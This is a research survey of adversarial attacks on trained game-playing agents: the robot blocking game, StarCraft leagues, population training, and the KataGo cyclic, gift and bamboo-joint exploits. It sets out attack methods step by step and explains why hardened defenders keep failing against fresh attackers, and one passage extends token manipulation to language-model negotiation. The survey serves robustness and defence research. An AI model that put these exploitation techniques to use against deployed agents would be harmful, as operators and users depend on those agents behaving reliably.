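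Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, gave the attacker in humanoid sumo a second network that learned to predict the defender's next move. Their attacker won 73% of matches, compared with 22% for the 2019 method in the same test. The 2019 method's low win rate was therefore due at least partly to a weak attack rather than a strong defender.

In *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021), the attacker in ant sumo learned to jump off the platform, because a robot that leaves before touching its opponent gets a draw. It avoided defeat in about 88% of matches, and masking the defender made almost no difference. Being hard to confuse through its senses does not protect an ant against an opponent that exploits the rules.

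### No single ranking of players

The players in the blocking game beat each other in a circle:

- The normal blocker beats the masked runner in 78% of matches.
- The masked runner beats the attacker in 99%.
- The attacker beats the runner with normal sight in 86%.
- The runner with normal sight beats the normal blocker in 52%.

No rating scale can put these four in order. That is surprising for a physical contest, because professional footballers and sumo wrestlers reliably beat amateurs. The lack of an order also undermines the usual reason for trusting self-play, that an agent able to beat its earlier versions should be better in general. *Defending against adversarial policies*, a follow-up internship project on the same game, found more such circles, although some were weak. In one, the narrowest win rate was only about 54%.

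### Hardening the runner and attacking again

Gleave and colleagues then hardened the runner by fine-tuning it on new matches for another 20 million steps, as many as the attacker had received. In single fine-tuning, the runner played only the attacker. In dual fine-tuning, it played either the attacker or the normal blocker, chosen at random for each match.

Both versions worked against the known attacker, whose win rate fell from 87% to around 10%. But with single fine-tuning, the runner lost its skill against the normal blocker. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because nothing in the new training rewards the network for keeping its old skills. Dual fine-tuning mostly prevented it, although the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner relied on cues that help against normal opponents but that an attacker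 can easily manipulate.

They then trained a new attacker from scratch against each hardened runner. The new attackers won at least as often as the first one had before the hardening. In the figures from Gleave and colleagues' presentation, the old attacker won 11% of matches against a hardened runner and the new one won 88%. Hardening raised the runner's win rate against the old attacker from 14% to 89%, but its win rate against the best attacker trained for each version fell from 14% to 12%.

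The new attackers lay flat on the ground and tripped the runner, whereas the first attacker had won without contact. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) takes this as a sign that the hardened runner is meaningfully more robust. The runner does seem harder to confuse by body position alone, but it lost just as often as before to an attacker trained with the same method as the first. Hardening might still have made a successful attack require more training.

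The new attacker also won 76% of matches against the original runner. This suggests that the runner could be tripped all along and that the first attacker happened to find a different weakness. But *Defending against adversarial policies* describes the new attacker as losing to the original runner, so this isn't settled.

Later experiments show that it is easier to keep a retrained defender from getting worse against ordinary opponents than to protect it from a new attack. Guo and colleagues varied the share of retraining matches played against the attacker from 0% to 100%. A larger share generally made the defender more resistant to that attacker but worse against ordinary opponents, and the best share differed between games. When half the matches were against the attacker, the runner's win rate against an ordinary blocker went from 60% to 59%. In ant sumo, no share helped, since retraining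 the defender doesn't remove the loophole in the rules.

The main re-attack result comes from one runner in one game. An obvious next step is to harden the defender against each new attacker, which the internship project tried with longer and longer turns for each side. With only a runner and one attacker, the advantage swung back and forth. Adding the normal blocker to half the matches stabilized the results, but a stable score against a familiar attacker doesn't show how the runner would do against a new one.

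Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATROL*, ran ten rounds of alternating retraining on the blocking game, a simulated table-tennis game called Pong, the strategy video game StarCraft II and a simple mathematical game. None of them settled. The same thing can happen with much stronger agents. In FAR AI's *Iterated adversarial training*, a Go program still lost to a freshly trained attacker after nine rounds. (Czempin and Gleave tried a different remedy, training the defender against many attackers at once.)

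### Hardened agents tested only on old attackers

Many later papers hardened their defenders but left out the second attack. According to *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), nearly every proposed defence targets one specific, known attack.

In a 2021 paper, Guo and colleagues trained an attacker to increase its own reward while reducing the defender's. These goals are the same in a zero-sum game, but in StarCraft II a player also earns rewards for things like collecting resources, which needn't hurt its opponent. Their attack won 98% of matches in that game, compared with 31% for the 2019 method.

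They then hardened one copy of each defender against the new attack and another against the 2019 attack, and tested both copies against both attackers. The table gives the percentage of matches that the defender won or drew. It leaves out ant sumo, where draws give almost every defender a high score.

| Game | Hardened on new attack, vs new attacker | Hardened on new attack, vs 2019 attacker | Hardened on 2019 attack, vs new attacker | Hardened on 2019 attack, vs 2019 attacker |
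|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty shootout | 68 | 66 | 35 | 73 |
| Blocking game | 93 | 94 | 86 | 91 |
| Humanoid sumo | 90 | 82 | 71 | 80 |
| StarCraft II | 89 | 99 | 4 | 87 |

In StarCraft II, the agent hardened on the 2019 attack scored 87% against that attack but only 4% against the new attacker, hardly better than the 2% it scored before any hardening. In the blocking game, the hardened agent scored 86% against a new attacker. How well protection carries over evidently depends a lot on the game.

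Guo and colleagues conclude that developers should harden agents against the strongest attack they have, because the resulting defenders also do well against weaker ones. The table supports that advice, but both attackers had trained against the original defenders and had no chance to adapt to the hardened ones. Despite the scores of 89% and 99% in StarCraft II, a new attacker trained against the hardened defenders could still win most of its matches, as happened with the runner in 2019.

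Bui and colleagues also tested their retrained defenders only against existing opponents, though they describe them as more resilient to any adversarial policy. In the blocking game, the runner trained against their strongest attacker beat it 88% of the time, while a runner hardened on the 2019 attack beat that same attacker only 46% of the time. This is good evidence that their attacker is more useful for training, but it can't show how the first runner would do if they ran their attack again on it.

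That extra test would have taken fairly little effort. Guo and colleagues report that their attack takes about 20 hours on a 32-processor server for the blocking game, and they already had the code. Running the attack once more against each hardened defender would have shown whether the protection lasted.

Two years later, in *PATROL*, some of the same researchers did run fresh attacks. They say that a new attacker can easily get around retraining. Their alternative, which aims for an equilibrium, trains two pairs of opposing agents together and has each agent practise against the strongest opponent available in the set. They then froze the trained agents and trained new attackers against them, for 30 million steps in the blocking game.

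These attackers generally won less often than attackers trained against ordinary self-play agents, and on average they did no better than the defender's own training partner. This is better evidence of resistance than a test against old attackers. But the defender can still lose often. In the blocking game, the PATROL runner lost 76% of its matches to the PATROL blocker it had trained with. The paper also proves that the method converges to an approximate equilibrium, but the proof assumes suitable learning rates and enough pairs, and the experiments used two pairs. Training took about 1.8 times as long as self-play.

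## Training against a population of opponents

A runner that trains against one attacker learns to beat that attacker's trick, and PATROL's two training pairs widened the range of tricks only slightly. In population training, the defender faces many separately trained opponents that keep learning, in the hope that one will already have tried whatever a future attacker discovers.

In its simplest form, it works like this:

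1. The developer creates one defender and $n$ opponents, each of which starts from different random network weights.
2. The opponents train against a frozen copy of the defender.
3. The defender trains against frozen copies of the opponents, meeting a randomly chosen one in each match.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the training budget runs out.

If the defender adapts too closely to one opponent, another can exploit the weakness this creates, which gives the defender an incentive to fix it. But the opponents may not differ from each other, and even eighty of them could all find the same weakness and miss a second one.

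### Best responses and dedicated exploiters

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a more deliberate way to choose the opponents. In the original version, from *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), each player starts with one policy that acts at random. The procedure plays all the current policies against each other, records the average payoffs in a table and uses them to compute a mixture of policies for each player. Reinforcement learning then trains a new policy for each player as an approximate best response to the other side's mixture. The new policies join the set, and the cycle repeats. The earlier example in which exploitability rose from 2 to 4 follows this procedure, with an equilibrium as the mixture.

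Lanctot and colleagues also give every policy in the set a minimum probability of being the training opponent. An agent trained only against equilibrium opponents gets no practice in the situations those opponents avoid, and an attacker may well bring those situations about.

The procedure's results depend on the quality of its best responses. According to *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022), learning them takes a lot of data and doesn't guarantee good ones, especially in complex tasks. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies the matches needed to fill in the payoff table as the main use of computation.

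Lanctot and colleagues tested a faster, parallel version on Laser Tag, a game in which two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with light beams. When they paired ordinary agents with partners from other training runs, the two players' combined score fell by 34% on the smallest map and 72% on the largest. With the parallel version, it fell by only 5.5% and 15%. This test is weak evidence about exploitation, because the partners were only held-out opponents and a lower combined score could simply mean that the players hit each other less often.

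Their results in Leduc poker are more informative because the game is small enough to compute exact best responses. PSRO and its parallel version did better against a fixed set of opponents than an older method, in which an agent trains against the average of its past play, but the older method produced less exploitable agents. Choosing a method by its results against the fixed opponents would have favoured the more exploitable agents.

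The best-known use of dedicated exploiters is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained a league of twelve learning agents for 44 days. Three were main agents, one for each of the game's playable races. Three main exploiters trained only to beat the main agents, and six league exploiters looked for strategies that would beat everyone in the league. Frozen copies of the agents were regularly added to the league, which grew to almost 900 players. The researchers periodically reset the exploiters to an early version trained on human games, which encouraged them to look for new weaknesses.

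Main agents played about half their matches against past players, and met the difficult ones more often. If the agent beats an opponent with probability $x$, the chance of choosing that opponent is proportional to $(1-x)^p$, where a larger $p$ puts more weight on hard opponents. With $p = 2$, an agent that beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time would play them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these matches. If opponents were chosen uniformly, a third of these matches would be against the opponent it already beats 90% of the time, and the agent could keep a good average while ignoring a rare strategy that defeats it.

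AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. However, it played under anonymous accounts, so opponents couldn't study it over many games, and Vinyals and colleagues say these matches did not directly measure how exploitable it was under repeated play. They also tested the main agents against held-out agents that followed particular human strategies, and the results improved steadily.

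The main exploiters won less often as training went on, which Vinyals and colleagues took as a sign of growing robustness. Huang, Wu and colleagues at Tencent rebuilt AlphaStar and instead concluded, in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, that its exploiters had gradually lost the ability to find weaknesses. As evidence that weaknesses remained, they point to published games in which strong human players easily beat the original AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the Cannon Rush, an early attack with gun towers built near the opponent's base. As with any failed attack, an exploiter could stop winning because its target is robust or because the exploiter itself is weak.

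Their own system, ROA-Star, assigns each exploiter a particular strategy. Some refine strategies that already work well for the main agent, and others try strategies it has barely explored. After ten days of training with equal computing resources, the main agents of ROA-Star and AlphaStar played every model from both leagues. ROA-Star's agent won 84% of its games on average, and AlphaStar's won 70%. Against their most difficult opponents, ROA-Star's agent won 44% and AlphaStar's won 1%. All the opponents came from the training runs, half of them from ROA-Star's own league, so this comparison may favor ROA-Star.

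Huang and colleagues then invited three professionals to play 20 games each against a version of ROA-Star trained for 50 days, and encouraged them to look for weaknesses. ROA-Star started well, but its win rate fell as they learned how it played. It drew 10–10 with two of them and beat the third 12–8. These opponents adapted to the finished agent, but each played only 20 games, far fewer than a trained attacker gets.

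### Replacing one adversary with several

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) tested more directly whether training against multiple adversaries helps. Their adversaries add small disturbances to the motor commands of a simulated walking robot.

"Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations" illustrates the problem with a single adversary through the example of a robot that has to walk east in a crosswind. If the adversary always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and it may fall over when the wind stops or changes direction. With several adversaries, some can blow from the north and others from the south, so the robot has to learn to walk carefully.

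Vinitsky and colleagues' main test swapped adversaries between training runs. Robots that had trained with one adversary did well against it but very badly against those from other runs, while robots that had trained with three did well against nearly all of them. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries that share a robot's training time may also be weaker, so they tested the robots with altered friction too. A one-legged robot, the Hopper, scored 472 without adversarial training, 913 with one adversary, 1,598 with three and 1,565 with five. A four-legged robot gained almost nothing from extra adversaries, scoring 3,206 with one and 3,272 with three.

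Training the Hopper against more than about three adversaries didn't help it further. This may be due more to the fixed training budget than to any limit to the value of variety, because the total number of training steps stayed the same and each adversary in a larger population got fewer of them.

The swapped adversaries had learned to disturb other robots, so they were held-out attackers. Nobody trained a new adversary against the finished robots. Training one would have been affordable, since all the experiments together cost about $100 in cloud computing.

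### Eighty opponents in Laser Tag

Czempin and Gleave trained defenders against populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents in a zero-sum version of Laser Tag, in which the player who gets hit loses a point. Every opponent trained for the same 25 million steps as the defender, so a larger population didn't leave each opponent with less training. They then froze the defenders and trained new attackers against them from scratch for up to 50 million steps, using the method from the original robot attack. Each setting had five defenders and three attackers per defender.

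An attacker counted as successful once it scored more points than the defender. Attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to beat defenders trained by self-play, although some of those defenders were hard to beat. Training defenders against larger populations generally slowed attacks, but the results were noisy and each further increase in population size helped less. Attackers needed almost twice as many steps to beat defenders trained against 80 opponents as to beat those trained by self-play.

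The defence increased total training 81-fold, from 25 million steps to about 2 billion, because all 80 opponents needed training too. The table compares the attacker's training budget with that total and includes the other game, Simple Push.

| Defender | Total training steps | Steps an average attacker needed | Attacker's share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser Tag, self-play | 25 million | Under 15 million | Under 60% |
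| Laser Tag, 80 opponents | 2,025 million | Under 30 million | Under 1.5% |
| Simple Push, 2 opponents | 75 million | At least 25 million | At least 33% |

In Laser Tag, the defender used 81 times as much computation to make the attacker use about twice as much. Czempin and Gleave argue that this can still be worthwhile. A company can limit how often anyone queries its agent, and it usually has far more computing power than a small-time attacker. Once an agent has stopped improving, more self-play usually achieves little, so training against extra opponents is a useful way for the developer to use spare resources. But an attacker has to find a working attack only once and can then use it against every copy of the agent.

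The defence also delayed attackers, but those that kept training eventually beat the population-trained defenders on average. Against self-play defenders, the average attacker got worse after about 20 million steps, so these defenders looked more robust by the end of the experiment. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training an attacker against self-play defenders was unstable. A real attacker would keep its best version, so the number of steps to the first success is probably a more relevant measure than final performance.

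### Messages that an optimal player would ignore

In Simple Push, two players move around a flat surface with two landmarks, one of which is the real target. Each wants to be closer to the target than the other, but only one player knows which landmark it is. The uninformed player has to work it out by watching the other move. (The paper calls the informed player the "defender" and the uninformed one the "aggressor", whichever of them is under attack.)

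At first, Czempin and Gleave could not exploit self-play agents in this game. Their attackers did no better than an ordinary opponent in either role. The researchers then let each player send the other one token per step from a fixed vocabulary. The tokens did not change how the players moved or scored. Because the game is zero-sum, an optimal player would ignore the other's tokens.

With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, an attacker in the informed role earned almost twice as much as an ordinary informed player after 25 million steps. An attacker in the uninformed role needed about 20 million steps to match an ordinary player and did only slightly better after 50 million. Czempin and Gleave think the informed player is better placed to attack because its opponent depends on it for information about the target.

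The experiments used vocabularies of 10, 25, 50 and 100 tokens. Attacks succeeded with 50 or more tokens and failed with fewer than 25, but the result at 25 is unclear. This fits the earlier observation that humanoid robots, whose opponents control more of their input, were easier to confuse than four-legged ones. But training also became slower and less stable as the vocabulary grew, so attacks on the defenders with more tokens may have succeeded because those defenders were less well trained.

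A defender can therefore fail to learn to ignore its opponent's messages, even though it is free to ignore them. Self-play may give it little reason to learn this. If its training partner never sends anything harmful, reacting to the tokens doesn't lower the defender's reward, so it can keep whatever reactions it happens to have. An attacker trained against the frozen defender can search for reactions that lead the defender to the wrong landmark. This explanation is a guess, because the experiment shows only that adding the channel made the attack possible. Replacing the tokens with a fixed value during an attack, as Gleave and colleagues did with the runner's view of its opponent, would show how much of the damage came directly from the messages.

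The tokens had no agreed meaning, so the attacker didn't need to lie. If the same thing happens in negotiation, checking a seller's statements for false claims would miss some manipulation, because wording could change what the buyer does without being untrue. Restricting messages to a short menu, such as a price and a delivery date, would give an attacker fewer ways to do this. The comparison is limited because these were small networks that learned about the tokens from scratch, while a language model has already learned what words mean and may find many irrelevant messages easy to dismiss. But a language model also has far more words to react to, and it can't ignore a seller altogether.

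Population training worked much better here than in Laser Tag. Czempin and Gleave trained the uninformed player with 2, 4, 8 and 16 opponents and found no clear benefit from having more than two. The resulting defenders did about as well under attack as a self-play agent does against its ordinary opponent. An attacker that trained twice as long as the defender gained an advantage, but not a large one. Perhaps the defender could no longer rely on the tokens because the two opponents used them differently.

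### Newer training methods and their final tests

Opponents that vary in other ways can still all attack with the same strength. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated running robot and an attacker that slightly alters what the robot observes. Robots trained against disturbances of one fixed size learned to handle that size, but their resistance did not carry over well to much smaller or larger disturbances. Training with random sizes gave broader protection.

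Their own method adjusts the attack to the situation. A strong disturbance on a narrow bridge can make the task impossible, so the robot learns nothing, while the same disturbance on open ground may be good practice. The method therefore aims to limit the attack so that the robot can still achieve the worst-case reward plus a chosen fraction $\alpha$ of the difference between the undisturbed and worst-case rewards. For example, if the highest possible reward is 100 without interference and 20 under the worst attack, then with $\alpha = 0.6$ the robot must still be able to achieve at least $20 + 0.6 \times 80 = 68$. That value of $\alpha$ gave the best results, and the robot outperformed robots trained with disturbances of random size at every disturbance size tested.

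The final test used the same attack formula as training, at different strengths. The formula uses neural network gradients to find the change in observations that should do the most harm at each moment. Schott and colleagues did not train a new attacker for these comparisons, so a learned attacker that plans over a whole run could do more damage, for example by steering the robot towards a place where a small disturbance is enough to do harm.

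In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for a simulated two-turbine wind farm. Turning the front turbine slightly away from the wind can steer its wake past the rear turbine and raise total output. An attacker falsifies the sensor readings, within limits, to make the controller turn the turbines badly.

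In the "arms race" run by Quick and colleagues, each new controller trained only against the latest attacker, and a new attacker then trained against that controller. Even in its worst test, the best resulting controller produced 7.9% more power than a farm without wake steering. A controller trained on ordinary random sensor errors produced 39% less in its worst test. Another method, which trained each controller against all earlier attackers, did not do best in this comparison, although it performed better in most rounds when there was no attack. Quick and colleagues warn that repeating the training with different random seeds would almost certainly change the results, so the comparison is at most weak evidence against large populations.

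The 7.9% figure also comes from a fixed set of attackers. Quick and colleagues picked the strongest controller and the strongest attacker that each method had produced during training and played them against each other. They did not train a new attacker against the winning controller, but in their training records, attackers optimized against particular arms-race controllers consistently beat those controllers. An older type of controller, which computes turbine angles from a physical model, has a simpler safeguard that held up better in one respect. Its limits stop false readings from pushing output below that of a farm without wake steering.

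*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) describes an arms race in which AI coding agents wrote the attacks and defences as programs. The attackers could send false data and commands inside a robot's software, which is more access than a manipulator usually has. In each of eight generations, five attackers faced one defender, and both sides could read their opponents' programs from the previous generation.

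In the third generation of a driving task, the defender added a program that took over the car's controls when something went wrong, and the car reached its goal against all five attackers. But those attackers had written their programs without seeing the new defence. One generation later, an attacker exploited a rule that switched the takeover program off whenever another program sent commands on the same channel, and the car crashed. In a walking task, a defended humanoid robot reached its goal in only 11 of 90 trials against attacks that could stop an undefended one. Benaharon and colleagues conclude that the defences helped locally but did not establish lasting robustness. Each task had only one eight-generation run.

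### How many opponents are enough?

Czempin and Gleave do not establish how the number of opponents needed grows with the complexity of the game. If it grows with the number of possible situations, population training will soon become impractical, because each opponent also takes longer to train in a bigger game. They think it more likely depends on the number of high-level strategies. Rock-paper-scissors has almost no situations, but a defender still needs to train against all three moves. A video game may have a huge number of possible screens but only a few sensible plans, so it could require few opponents.

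Simple Push supports this view. The players can stand in a huge number of positions, but only a few strategies are worth trying, and two opponents were enough. Laser Tag allows more variation in how to move, hide and shoot, and attackers still needed somewhat longer when the population grew to 80. The number of inputs also matters, since the attack on Simple Push worked only after the researchers added the message channel. But the number of inputs may affect whether a weakness exists more than how many opponents it takes to remove it. This remains a hypothesis, because it rests on two games that differ in several ways.

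The answer also depends on how the defender is tested. When Lanctot and colleagues tested Laser Tag players with partners from other training runs, five levels of best responses worked about as well as ten, with losses of 15.6% and 15.0%. Czempin and Gleave trained new attackers and still saw some benefit at much larger population sizes. The two studies also differed in training methods and scoring, but a test with held-out opponents can easily stop showing improvement before a test with an adaptive attacker does.

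Relying on random starting weights for variety is also wasteful. Suppose a game has $k$ strategies and each opponent settles on one of them at random, with equal probability. The average number of opponents needed to cover all of them is

$$k\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1k\right).$$

If each opponent uses one strategy, chosen uniformly at random, it takes 5.5 opponents on average to cover three strategies and about 72 to cover twenty. A strategy that only one opponent in a hundred would find takes 100 opponents on average to first appear. Real opponents keep adapting to the defender, so fewer should be needed, but a large population may still miss rare strategies.

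Choosing the strategies deliberately should therefore require fewer opponents. Huang and colleagues tested this with their StarCraft exploiters. After five days of training, AlphaStar's main agent won 6% of its games against its most difficult opponent. Giving the exploiters random strategies to pursue raised this to 12%, and choosing the strategies by how well the main agent played them, or how little it had explored them, raised it to 21%. All versions used the same computing resources. However, the opponents in this test were the other versions' main agents, none of which had trained specifically to beat the agent being tested.

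## Go programs trained on known attacks

The population experiments used small networks in simple games, and the simulated robots before them were clumsy by human standards, so a more skilled agent might be harder to exploit. Researchers can test this directly with KataGo, a free program that plays Go better than any human. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that Go should also favour the defender. An attacker can only make legal moves, and because the game is zero-sum, a program doesn't have to sacrifice ordinary strength to become robust.

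### The cyclic attack

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* how the program combines a neural network with search. The network takes a position and outputs plausible moves and each side's chance of winning. The search then plays out some of those moves, runs the network on the resulting positions and corrects the first estimates. Each pass through this growing tree of continuations is called a visit. With one visit, KataGo relies on the network's initial output, while with 4,096 it checks thousands of continuations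 before every move.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze KataGo and trained attackers against it. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. When searching ahead, they used that network to predict KataGo's replies. They trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones.

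Their first attacker exploited the end of the game. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo without search sometimes passed while it was behind under the computer scoring rules. This attacker won 99.9% of games after training that cost 0.13% as much as KataGo's. The team then added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The team repeated the training against the patched program, and the new attacker found a much more serious weakness, which works like this:

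1. The attacker places a group of stones that KataGo can surround.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker surrounds the ring from outside and gradually takes away its liberties.
4. KataGo could still save the ring by capturing the group inside, but its network rates the ring as safe, so it plays elsewhere.
5. The attacker fills the last liberty and captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game.

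For most of such a game, the network estimates KataGo's chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. In the example on *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website of recorded games, the estimate is still high many moves after KataGo's position has become hopeless.

This cyclic attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Training the attacker took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, or 10% by Tseng and colleagues' later, higher estimate of KataGo's training compute. KataGo had been public since 2019 and was used by professionals and enthusiasts, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

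The attacker is otherwise a poor player and loses to human amateurs. The results form a circle, as in the robots' blocking game, because the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats the amateurs, and the amateurs beat the attacker. The attacker's network has about 1 million parameters, compared with KataGo's 47 million.

Wang and colleagues tested the same attacker, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but a player this weak would normally lose every game, and the attacker's search was still predicting KataGo's moves rather than its opponent's.

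Humans transferred the attack much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his own against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used cyclic attacks on several more programs, including Tencent's FineArt. An attacker can therefore find a weakness by practising on a public program and use it against a private one.

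### How much more search helps

Increasing the number of visits is the simplest defence because it requires no retraining. It helped KataGo against the original attacker, but the benefit grew slowly as visits increased. The attacker still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits per move and 72% of 50 games at ten million, when a single move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

Search relies on the same network to judge the positions it reaches. If the network rates the ring as safe in nearly all of them, searching more continuations changes little until the search reaches the capture itself. Search can therefore correct a mistake that becomes obvious after two moves much more easily than one that takes thirty moves to punish.

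A higher visit count also slows the attacker's training, because a defender that searches more takes longer to play each practice game. Most of the later attackers therefore practised only against defenders with up to 512 visits. Some of the resulting attacks still worked at 65,536 visits and others failed at 4,096, so a win rate is hard to interpret without the visit count.

### Training on hand-built positions

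In December 2022 the KataGo team began starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more examples. By May 2023 the original attacker lost all 50 games against the newest network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits.

Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the hardened networks. It won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring, though in a slightly different way.

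Tseng and colleagues continued these attacks against later versions of KataGo. A retrained cyclic attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 network, which had trained on cyclic positions for a year. In February 2024 the KataGo team added positions from this attacker to the training data, and by May its win rate had dropped to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which won 75% of games against the May network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

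Tseng and colleagues' summary is that fine-tuning raised the cyclic attacker's win rate against this defence from 0% back to 92%, using 8% as much compute as the defence. The win rates at 4,096 visits and above are all lower than 92%, so that figure must come from shorter searches. The 8% compares the attacker's total training compute with KataGo's, most of which was unrelated to defence.

The extra training for the three re-attacks took about 1,155, 1,098 and 293 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor). The last attack took the least training and had the highest win rate, although KataGo's training had covered more positions by then. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the second was slow because it had a long practice schedule and had settled on a narrow version of the attack that was hard to improve. Three attacks with different schedules can't establish whether later attacks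 generally need less training.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also tested whether KataGo had weaknesses unrelated to rings. They took an early version of the original attacker, from before it had discovered the cyclic attack, and trained it against the December 2023 network. The new attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits using what they call the gift attack. Its total training was 6% of KataGo's.

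In this attack, KataGo lets its opponent capture two stones and relies on capturing one back. This exchange is usually harmless, but Go's superko rule forbids repeating an earlier board position, and the attacker arranges the moves so that KataGo's recapture would break the rule. Because KataGo can't take the stone, one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life, which ruins KataGo's position.

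KataGo had trained with the superko rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of the research, KataGo's developer reports that changing the superko rule doesn't change the network's predictions for these positions. The rule almost never affects the best move, and similar shapes turn up in ordinary games without causing trouble. His best guess is that the network learned to treat the shape as harmless and missed the rare exception.

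The gift attack is less robust than the cyclic one. The damage comes within two or three moves, so extra search corrects the mistake more easily. The attack is also difficult for humans to learn, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, and needs more precision as KataGo searches more. After KataGo trained on positions from the attack, the attacker lost all 200 test games at 512 visits. But the year of training on cyclic positions had not removed this weakness, and a test that used only cyclic attackers would have missed it.

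### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Only a tiny share of the games in KataGo's official training dealt with attacks, because the program had to stay useful to ordinary players. Tseng and colleagues ran a more intensive defence, called iterated adversarial training, for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then froze the defender and trained the attacker until it found a way to win again or used up its training budget.

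The defender quickly learned to beat each attacker, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It also kept its resistance to earlier attackers, helped by training data from all previous rounds. But it rarely reached a 100% win rate, even though its opponents were terrible players.

After the ninth round of defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a final attacker that the defender never trained against. The attacker won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. As with the hardened robot runner, the defender's success against every known attacker gave it little protection against a new one.

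The attackers in rounds 5, 6 and 8 did badly once the defender used 16 visits or more, but the ninth attacker could beat all the earlier defenders, including the ones from those rounds. Tseng and colleagues think the three unsuccessful attackers had got stuck during training. A team that ran out of money after round 8 might therefore have wrongly concluded that the hardening had worked.

All nine attackers captured rings. They differed mainly in the group inside each ring, which was sometimes large, sometimes tiny and sometimes involved in a fight over repeated captures. A person who knows how to beat one of these attacks could almost certainly beat them all.

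### The separately trained attackers

Each of the nine attackers was developed from the one before, so they might have played in similar ways. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained another attacker against the final defender, starting from the same early version that led to the gift attack. This attacker had no access to the intermediate defenders, but it still learned to capture rings and won 81% of games at 512 visits.

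The attack uses a shape called a bamboo joint, two pairs of stones with a gap between them. The joint is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the owner can play at the other. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring containing several of these joints. In one game FAR AI published, the first joint appears at move 24 and a large ring has formed by move 102. The attacker then threatens to split a joint, and KataGo connects it by filling the ring's last liberty, which lets the attacker capture everything. KataGo could instead have captured one of the many stones the attacker had left exposed.

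At 4,096 visits, this attacker won only 4% of games. Another attacker, which started from the original cyclic attacker and passes on its first few moves, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. The defence was a real improvement over the original KataGo, which lost almost every game to its attacker at 4,096 visits. The hardened version won nearly every game against both new attackers when it searched eight times as much.

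The attackers used 600 visits, slightly more than a defender with 512, but the difference doesn't explain their wins. The gift attacker and these two still won between 13% and 29% of games against defenders using 512 visits when the attackers didn't search at all.

The two attackers might have improved with more training, although their progress had levelled off. The original cyclic attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The last attacker of the nine rounds also shows that the same defender has weaknesses at 65,536 visits. A developer could reasonably report that this defence makes attacks harder to find, but not that 4,096 visits makes the program safe.

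The defence also made the program weaker in ordinary play. The original KataGo beat the hardened version in 66% of games at 4,096 visits, although both remained far stronger than any human.

### A different kind of network

The original KataGo network is mostly convolutional, so each layer combines information from nearby points. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method might fail on large groups. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can directly combine information from distant parts of the board.

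Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch through self-play. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original cyclic attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After retraining, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits.

They also trained a convolutional network with the same self-play method, and it too was highly vulnerable to the retrained attacker, so the attack wasn't specific to transformers. In both networks the weakness appeared early in training and generally grew as the program became stronger. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play itself is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore unusual rings. A much deeper transformer might still do better.

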